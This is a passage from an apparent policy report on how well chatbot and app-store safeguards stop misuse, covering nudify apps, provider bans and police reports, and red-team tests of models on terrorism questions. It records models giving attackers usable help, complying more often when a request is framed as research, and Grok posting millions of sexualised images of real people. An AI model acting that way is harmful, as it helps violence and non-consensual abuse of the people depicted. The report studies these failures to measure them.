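These measures make it easier to switch assistants, which could reduce safety if the new one has weaker safeguards. A phone maker could sell the default position to a company with such an assistant, just as Huawei moved its Turkish customers to Yandex. Many of the phone maker's customers would then have weaker safeguards without having looked for them.

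### From a careful product to an uncensored one

Google and Bing do nearly the same job, but a person whom ChatGPT has just refused wants something it will not provide. The reasons for staying with a product may therefore have quite different strengths in the two cases.

Inattention probably matters most before a product refuses a request. Someone who wants help with a cruel prank may open ChatGPT out of habit, which raises the first-choice share. Once ChatGPT refuses, however, that person will almost certainly notice that it is the wrong tool. The estimate that 34 percent of people never reconsider their search engine is therefore weak evidence of how many would give up after a refusal.

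Allcott and colleagues tested how people respond when a product gets worse. They offered some participants $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for half of them the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, so the best ones tended to appear at the bottom. People in this half who took the offer rated Bing lower than other participants did, but Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. People may therefore put up with a search engine that has become less useful. But the participants still got all the same results, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request gives people none of what they asked for.

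Switching also took almost no effort in the experiment, since it meant changing one browser setting, whereas running an uncensored model on one's own computer takes far more. An uncensored chatbot on an ordinary website would remove most of that effort, so this barrier depends on how such models reach the public.

Unfamiliarity is probably the strongest barrier to switching for now. Most people who use Google have heard of Bing, while many chatbot users may not know that uncensored models exist. But a single trial can remove this barrier. A person who tries an uncensored model for harmless roleplay learns where to find it and how well it works. If they later want help with something harmful, they may turn to that model first, in which case no careful provider will see the request.

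Whether people switch products also depends on how strong their motive is. In the experiment, $1 was enough to move nearly a third of searches to Bing, because many people hardly cared which search engine they used. Casual misusers may care just as little about their requests. Someone planning a serious crime could value an answer at far more than the $25 that did not persuade some Google users to switch.

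The share of users who left Google, 1.2 percent, is therefore not an estimate of the displacement rate, because Google was still answering all of their questions. The closest equivalent to a refused chatbot user would be someone whose Google searches suddenly returned nothing, and the experiment included no such users.

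## What do app stores and search engines keep out of reach?

Someone refused by a chatbot still has to find another tool, and most people would look in a search engine or an app store. Google dominates web search, and phone owners get most of their apps from Google Play or Apple's App Store. If Google and Apple keep a harmful tool out of their listings, casual misusers may never find it, which would lower the displacement rate.

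Nudify tools are apps, websites and bots that make fake nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. They are a good test of this idea because both app stores ban them and researchers have measured in some detail how people reach them.

### How young people found the tools

Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in autumn 2024. According to Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 2 percent said they had used technology to make fake nudes of someone else. Thorn asked these 24 people how they had learned about the tools they used, and they could give more than one answer:

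- social media: 71 percent
- a search engine: 53 percent
- a direct link from someone else: 25 percent

Seventy percent said they had downloaded the app they used from their device's app store, and 30 percent said they had not needed to download anything.

With only 24 respondents, the true app-store figure could be anywhere between about 50 and 84 percent from sampling error alone. Other people surveyed may have made such images without admitting it, and Thorn calls the data "directional". Some of the 24 also named ordinary products such as Photoshop and Snapchat, so some of those downloads may not have been nudify apps.

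Several of the motives the 24 respondents gave look like casual misuse. One 18-year-old had acted on a dare, and a 15-year-old was curious to see the result. People like these might have given up if the tools had been hard to find. But all 24 had succeeded, and anyone who looked for a tool and found none would have told Thorn they had never made such an image. The survey therefore shows that people found the tools through app stores and search engines, but it cannot show how often stores and search engines kept people from finding them.

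### How visitors reach nudify websites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online abuse, published the largest study of these tools. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites where people could upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Similarweb estimates that the sites together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

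That figure measures visitors to the sites, not people who made fake nudes. The researchers appear to have added up each site's visitors, so someone who used three sites would count three times. They also included face-swap and image-editing tools that lacked safeguards, which some people presumably visited for innocent reasons. The ten largest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. A few months' growth is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two groups probably chose quite different sites.

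The study also broke down the visits to the ten largest sites by how people arrived:

| Route to the site | Visits, December 2025 to February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Direct visits are mostly those in which someone types the address or uses a bookmark, so they could continue even if every search engine removed these sites from its results. Removal could immediately stop at most a quarter of visits, plus some of those that come through links, because people often use a search engine to find the pages that contain the links.

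The longer-term effect of delisting could be larger, because returning visitors who type a site's address had to learn it somewhere first. Repeat visits may also explain why social media accounts for under 4 percent of visits here, although 71 percent of Thorn's respondents had learned about their tools that way. Thorn asked how people discovered a tool, whereas Similarweb records how they arrived on each visit. Delisting a site mainly affects newcomers, and a casual misuser is likely to be one.

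Search engines did little to keep newcomers from finding nudify tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo led to the tools from the first page of results. Many of the links were in articles recommending the "best" tools, including one on a website about crochet. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes an earlier study by the institute, which found much the same in 2025. Bing did worst, returning a nudify tool as the first result for all three terms tested.

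Chatbots did much better. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Copilot and DeepSeek for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. One request to each is limited evidence, but it suggests that such tools could become harder to find as more people use chatbots instead of search engines.

### What the app stores removed

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that campaigns to hold large technology companies to account, investigated Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026, testing apps on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. It published the first report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, in January. For the second, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, it tested the first ten results for each of seven search terms. For the third, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, it searched from accounts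 registered to a 13-year-old boy.

| Report | Apps that could undress women | Downloads of those apps | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | 20 on Google Play, 18 on the App Store | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The download figures are a poor measure of how many people made fake nudes. They count every download of an app since its release, and many of the apps are general photo or video editors that can also undress people. The January report covered 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores, with an average of 11 million downloads each. The October apps averaged about 41 million. The October searches included broad terms for photo and video editing, which probably brought in far more popular apps, so the eightfold rise in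 downloads does not mean that undressing people became eight times as popular in nine months. One app in the January report that offered ready-made templates for removing clothes had just over 10,000 downloads.

The reports are better evidence of how the stores handled people looking for such an app. In April, about 40 percent of the apps in each store's top search results could show a woman nude or scantily clad. Both stores ban nudify apps but also ran advertisements for them, and their search boxes suggested further terms that led to more of them, so the stores were hardly acting as a barrier.

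Apple and Google removed apps after others pointed them out. After the January report, Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. In April, Apple removed another 15 and Google another seven. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

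This pressure seems to have had some effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps easily in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches found none in June. By October both stores were blocking searches for the most obvious terms, according to the Tech Transparency Project. The boy's accounts could still download dozens of apps that undressed people, even with parental controls on, because developers set their own age ratings and many of the apps looked like ordinary editors.

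The stores had therefore made apps that advertised their purpose harder to find, but left many others available that served the same purpose. That may still protect some people. A teenager who searches for an obvious term and gets no results may lose interest, and one who downloads a face-swap app for fun may never learn what else it can do. None of these studies followed people whose searches failed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

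### Apps that hide what they do

Some developers hide the nudify function from the stores. Lin Cheng-chih (2026) reports in the Taiwanese outlet Yam News that the research group AI Forensics traced 444 related app records. Some apps posed as tools for pet portraits or hairstyles and showed the nudify function mainly to people who arrived through particular advertisements. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. The group also identified more than 84,000 matching advertisements on Meta's platforms since January.

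Apple said that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had changed the content afterwards. It removed 19 of the apps after journalists sent it the relevant web addresses. It had already tightened its rules against hidden features in October. The software developer and blogger Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, doubts that the tighter rules will help, since the old rules also banned such apps and reviewers cannot see what a developer will switch on later.

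In these cases, people found the app through an advertisement rather than the store's own search. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that many developers of face-swap apps write tame descriptions for the stores while advertising on pornography sites. Cleaning up search results does not affect someone who follows an advertisement straight to an app's page. The Tech Transparency Project found that even apps removed from the stores kept working on phones that already had them.

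### Ways around the two stores

Websites are the simplest way around the stores. A nudify site works in a phone's browser without review by Apple or Google, and users can usually save it to the home screen, where it looks much like an app. Websites can also ignore the stores' age ratings. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, only two of the 163 sites accessible in Britain checked that users were over 18.

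Bots inside messaging apps also remain within reach. The institute found at least 36 nudify bots on Telegram, a messaging service with light moderation. When Telegram removes one, its operators quickly replace it, and many of the bots give users a backup address in advance. Apple and Google distribute the Telegram app but do not review its bots. The only step fully under their control would be to remove Telegram from their stores, which would also affect all its legitimate users. Both companies also sell the in-app currency that many of the bots accept, which indirectly helps fund services their own stores prohibit.

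Some people avoid companies entirely by running open-weight image models on their own computers, out of sight of any store or payment company.

Competition law is now opening phones to rival app stores. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow them on iPhones, and some established developers can offer apps from their own websites. A Japanese law that took full effect in December 2025 also requires Apple and Google to allow rival stores. Apple still checks the apps in these stores for malware and fraud, but it does not apply all of its own store's content rules to them. In February 2025 a rival store in the EU began offering a pornography app for the iPhone, which Apple's own store would have rejected.

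Android has long let people install apps from outside Google Play after showing them a warning. In 2025 Google announced that developers of such apps would have to verify their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. The check could make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, but Google does not use it to judge what an app does.

The count of nudify apps covered only Apple's and Google's stores, so it does not show whether rival stores make the tools easier to find. Rival stores may add little risk, since anyone with a browser can already reach nudify websites. The risk would be larger if a rival store became popular and showed such apps to people who were not looking for them.

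### The argument over control

Apple argues that a single store with human reviewers protects people from malware, fraud and content unsuitable for children. It called the pornography app dangerous, especially for children, and blamed the European Commission for forcing it to allow the app. Google defended its identity checks on similar grounds, reporting that it found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in those on Google Play. Both companies also have money at stake, since they take up to 30 percent of what users spend inside apps.

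Competition authorities reply that safety does not require a monopoly over distribution. The Digital Markets Act lets Apple take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone, and the Japanese law makes exceptions for security, privacy and the protection of young people. In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Department of Justice accused Apple of invoking privacy and security only when doing so suited its business. Apple itself lets people install software on Macs from outside its store.

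The nudify findings partly support the authorities, because Apple and Google had full control of their stores and still listed these apps, advertised them and took a share of the revenue. But a rival store would not necessarily do better, and concentration made the problem easier to correct. Campaigners and officials had only two companies to persuade, and the most obvious search results disappeared within months. With twenty popular stores, they would have had to persuade twenty companies, some of which would have seen nothing wrong with the apps.

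A few companies have similar power over the websites. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, serves 58 percent of the 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, and together with the hosting company Vercel it serves about three-quarters. Unlike a search engine, these companies could disrupt a site even for people who know its address. But the sites' operators could soon move to other providers, so the institute expects lasting disruption to require several providers to act together.

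## How much misuse do the largest products stop?

App stores and search engines can only affect people who are still looking for a tool. Most AI users already have a chatbot, so the second premise depends on what the chatbot's provider does after someone types a harmful request. A large provider can intervene at several points, some of them weeks after the first message.

### From a refusal to a call to the police

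In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI set out the steps it takes with ChatGPT:

| Step | What happens | Does it need a central operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or answers in general terms without practical instructions | No, but anyone who has the weights can alter the model |
| Separate filters | Software scans messages, files and patterns of behaviour | In practice yes, because people who run a model themselves can leave the filters out |
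| Human review | Trained staff read flagged conversations and look at the user's earlier activity | Yes |
| Ban | The provider closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another | Yes |
| Report | The provider alerts the police, a child-protection body or, for some teenagers, a parent | Yes |

The later steps can catch misuse that a refusal cannot. A single message may look harmless even when a series of them, spread over several conversations, points to a plan, and only a company that can see the whole series will notice. OpenAI says it informs the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not specified a target, a weapon and a time.

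OpenAI's systems detected both the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the Florida man whom the company reported to the FBI, but it handled the two cases differently. Park reported that the Florida man had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. The reviewers therefore had to act on claims they could not check.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025 without telling the police. About eight months later, the shooter killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. In a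 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that it discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported.

Deciding whom to report is hard partly because dangerous users are rare. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning serious violence, and that a filter catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous people along with 9,999 harmless ones, and staff would have to tell them apart. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone would reduce false alarms but miss more of the dangerous people. The small team that reads disturbing ChatGPT conversations cannot keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

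### What the providers count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to the transparency page of Anthropic (2026). That was nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
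| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The total of 1.45 million bans is also Anthropic's, as reproduced in No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a collection of figures on account closures.

Misuse of Claude is unlikely to have grown eightfold in six months. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. The newest count also covers breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries can use Claude. Anthropic gives a single total for all these reasons, so someone banned for signing up from an unsupported country may count the same as someone banned for planning a murder. But Anthropic already used this wider definition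 for late 2025, so the definition alone cannot explain the latest increase.

Some of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 in the first half of 2026, equal to about 11 percent of the appeals, up from 3 percent in the previous half-year. Most banned users did not appeal, so the number of mistakes could be much higher, though people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal when they lose one.

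Both companies also report suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic filed 15,079. Based on Sensor Tower's user numbers for May, that is roughly 115 reports per million monthly users for ChatGPT and 62 for Claude. Claude may attract fewer offenders, Anthropic may detect a smaller share of them, or the companies may count differently. OpenAI says its total includes follow-up reports and can include more than one report about the same user or file.

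Most of these reports probably have little to do with how a chatbot could help an offender. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. These reports were about people uploading material that already existed. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or other kinds of exploitation.

The numbers for violence and political manipulation are much smaller. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. With more than a billion users, 200 referrals could mean that serious threats are rare, that OpenAI reports only the most serious ones, or that it misses most of them.

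In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that it had disrupted two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the operations used invented journalists and a sham think tank to spread political messages. OpenAI has published such reports for two and a half years, but they are case studies of operations it found, and it cannot count those it missed.

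### Why a count of bans is not a block rate

To calculate a block rate, one needs to know how many attempts succeeded as well as how many the provider stopped:

block rate = attempts stopped ÷ (attempts stopped + attempts that succeeded)

A company that reports stopping 1,000 misuse attempts could have a block rate of 91 percent or 10 percent, depending on whether it missed 100 others or 9,000. If the company then bought better detection software, its count would rise even if the number of attempts had not.

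The number of bans is also a poor measure of how many attempts were stopped. A ban may come after the chatbot has given the person what they wanted, and someone with five accounts can be banned five times. Counting bans as successes would include the ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, which didn't prevent the shooting.

A provider may also see only part of an operation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that these operators seldom use only one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model. OpenAI could close that operator's ChatGPT accounts without knowing whether the work continued elsewhere.

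None of these figures includes refusals, which probably account for most of the casual misuse that is blocked. The man who asked how to poison a dog would not appear in any report unless OpenAI also banned him. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be far more useful for estimating a block rate if it included results from checks on random samples of conversations, which could reveal harmful requests that the filters missed.

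### A test with a known number of attempts

Researchers can work without the missing total by making the harmful requests themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, did this on an unusually large scale. It published the results of its pilot in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* in July 2026.

The group put questions based on real terrorist activity to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test was a single question in English, with no second try after a refusal. The questions came in three versions, where the person stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher. Graders also judged whether an answer gave "uplift", meaning useful help beyond what someone could easily find with a web search.

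The models refused completely in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the material anyway, so counting refusals by the first sentence alone would overstate them. The article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that 32 percent of all responses gave an attacker usable help. Some responses were therefore neither full refusals nor much use to an attacker.

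The models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42 percent when requests with the same technical content were said to be for research. People who act on impulse may be more likely to say what they want and why, in which case the 17 percent figure is the better guide to casual misuse. Someone who has planned ahead has more reason to invent an innocent purpose.

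A model cannot check whether a user is really a researcher, and a rule that ignores the stated purpose would also turn away real researchers. OpenAI has accepted that drawback for teenagers. Rijo reported that, under changes OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from them even when nothing suggests that they intend violence. To apply such a rule, the provider must know or estimate the user's age.

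The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring guns. Developers seem to have trained their models hardest to refuse requests about the most notorious subjects. Help with a knife attack may add less danger than help with a bomb, because a knife attack needs little technical knowledge, but far more people could carry one out.

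Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, and all the compliance from these two counted as usable help, the other 25 gave usable help in about 27 percent of responses. The two altered models raised the average, but most of the usable help came from models whose safeguards were still in place.

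Tech Against Terrorism found that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral did worst. But only four of the 27 models were closed, which is too few to establish that closed models in general refuse no better than open ones. The result is stronger evidence that an open-weight model can refuse well as long as nobody alters it.

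The overall average is a poor guide to the block rate of mass-market products because it gives a small model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because a real attacker could ask follow-up questions and the pilot covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. That is reasonable for the models themselves, but a test of single answers leaves out a hosted product's reviewers, who might ban or report the person after a bad answer.

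The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in December 2025, with testers posing as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and the results were worse. On average, the chatbots assisted about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in only 12 percent of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the gap between three-quarters and a third does not mean that popular products are worse than obscure ones. Some of the products may also have improved since. Google and OpenAI said their newer models were safer, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

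The tests support the second premise only for some products and some subjects. Claude will probably refuse a person who openly asks for help with a bomb, but one of the more compliant chatbots may well help on the first try when asked about a less notorious weapon.

### Attackers who used ordinary products

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A link does not mean the attackers needed AI, since some may have asked a chatbot for things they could have found elsewhere in minutes.

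The announcement of the tracker's results does not name the 11 tools, but reports on individual attacks identify some mass-market products. IBTimes UK reported that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. The Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Digital Public Square adds that AI may have played a part in attacks in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland, but does not name the products.

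These people had serious intentions and still used the best-known chatbot. This gives some support to the first premise in the kind of misuse where it seemed weakest, since one might expect an attacker to choose an unmonitored model. The same cases count against the second premise, because ChatGPT did not prevent either attack.

The tracker probably overstates how often attackers choose ordinary products. Hosted chatbots leave records that investigators can request, and OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. If an attacker runs a model on a laptop and then destroys the laptop, the police might never learn that AI was involved. The tracker also omits people who gave up after a refusal, because there was no attack to investigate. These gaps make it impossible to calculate from the 30 cases how often attackers choose ordinary products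 first, or how often those products stop them.

People's habit of using familiar products also helps the police. When someone confides a violent plan to ChatGPT, OpenAI has a chance to notice, as it did with the Florida man, even if the model's refusals are poor. A provider that bans such a person without reporting them loses that chance, at least until it finds their next account.

### Users in crisis

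A chatbot's safeguards also protect people who aren't trying to misuse it, such as those who talk to it about suicide, develop delusions during long conversations or become dependent on it. Most of these people did not pick a chatbot for its lack of safeguards, so market data is a much better guide to which product they use first than it is for people who want to misuse one.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belonged to more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that the percentages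 correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same percentage showing signs of suicidal planning or intent would have been about 1.35 million people.

The estimates are rough because small errors in detecting rare conversations can change them a lot. They also describe people who were already in distress and do not show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

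In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and direct people to help. It estimated from real conversations that responses falling short of its own standards became 65 percent less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent less common where users seemed emotionally dependent. Users did not have to install or choose anything. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which only a company that hosts the models can do.

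Clinicians recruited by OpenAI compared the models' answers to difficult conversations. On suicide and self-harm, they found that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. That is a smaller improvement than OpenAI's estimate of 65 percent, but the two figures use different baselines, so they need not agree. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of ratings. There is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but its size is uncertain, and neither measure shows whether fewer people came to harm.

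OpenAI did not publish the number of bad responses before the change, so the number of people who benefited is unknown. Suppose one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had received a bad response each week. A 65 percent reduction would have spared about 78,000 people a week. The same reduction in a chatbot with a thousandth of ChatGPT's users would have spared about 78.

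A large product's errors reach as many people as its safeguards do. Until OpenAI updated GPT-5, everyone who used the default model had a version that handled conversations about mental health emergencies worse. In OpenAI's hardest automated tests, that version met the company's standards in 77 percent of conversations about suicide and self-harm and only 27 percent of those about other mental health emergencies. The updated version scored 91 and 92 percent, respectively.

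Alerts to other people have proved less dependable. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's and receive a warning if OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress. In October 2026, Chakarian reported that these safeguards had failed to alert parents in cases involving suicide (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). Alerts also work only if a parent has linked the accounts, whereas a better default model also helps teenagers whose parents have not.

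## What happened when a mass-market product had weak safeguards?

Events on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26 give a rare indication of how many ordinary users would misuse a product if it let them, which tests of chatbots cannot show. Nudify tools had existed for years on specialised websites. From late December 2025, Grok offered a similar function for free and in public, on a network where millions of people had already posted photographs of themselves.

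On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok's account and ask for a change to the person's clothes. Grok then posted the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that this single reply replaced what had previously taken four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo of the victim, generating the picture in private and publishing it somewhere else.

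### The surge and the two restrictions

Requests to Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. DW reported that Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis in ten minutes at midday on 2 January.

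On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The British government said this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service (Nolan 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). One victim told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to subscribers.

On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website. The website did not require users to log in, according to *Grok'd*, an analysis by the British research group Centre for Information Resilience.

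### What regulators have done since

Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok in January. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. CIR describes a resulting gap in British online safety law, which seems to cover an image generator built into a social network but not the same generator on a website where users keep the results to themselves.

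The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers must have adequate technical safeguards against such images before they sell an AI system in the EU. The law should therefore cover general products like Grok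 as well as specialised nudify tools. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission does not enforce the ones it already had.

### Counting the images

Several groups measured what Grok's account posted. The best-known estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and is described in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. AI Forensics published an earlier sample in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), made an hourly count for Bloomberg, which appears in full in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

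| Count | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 images out of 4.6 million | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images out of 4.4 million | at least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
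| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | images posted by Grok's account | about 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | 2.94% to 3.05% yielded intimate images, probably without consent |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images and used an AI tool to classify them. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to all 4.6 million images. With so large a sample, chance alone would change the estimated total by only about 30,000 either way. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of 23,000 overall. Because 101 is a small number, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

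The estimate depends far more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The group counted an image as sexualised if it was a photorealistic picture of someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at users' requests, so its estimate of 3 million includes pictures of invented people and any pictures users requested of themselves. The number made without consent is unknown.

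The New York Times figure is lower partly because it covers only women. Times reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify which images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. They call the figure conservative.

Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour does not look exaggerated, since the other two estimates imply higher averages of about 11,400 and 8,300.

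### Seventy-nine in total, or per site?

Bloomberg compared Oh's figure with five other leading websites for such content, which "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". If 79 is the five sites' combined total, Grok made about 85 times as many images as all five combined. If it is the average for each site, Grok made 17 times as many. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot both take 79 as the combined total, but they were summarising Oh's published results and give no further evidence, so the safer claim is that Grok made at least 17 times as many.

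Even that ratio probably compares only publicly visible images. Ten leading nudify sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, or about 50,000 an hour, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Oh may have chosen different sites, but 79 images an hour is implausibly low as a total for the leading ones. Most users presumably keep their pictures to themselves or share them privately. Her count also left out what people made on Grok's own website, where Wired had found even more disturbing material, according to heise online.

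X therefore became by far the largest public source of these images. How much it added to the total, private images included, is unknown.

### Three percent after the restrictions

The study by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology is the most careful count, but it covers only the period after both restrictions. X had turned down their request for research data, so they used ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times and recorded the latest conversations. Of about 2 million conversations, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and the researchers could still retrieve images from 50,041 of these.

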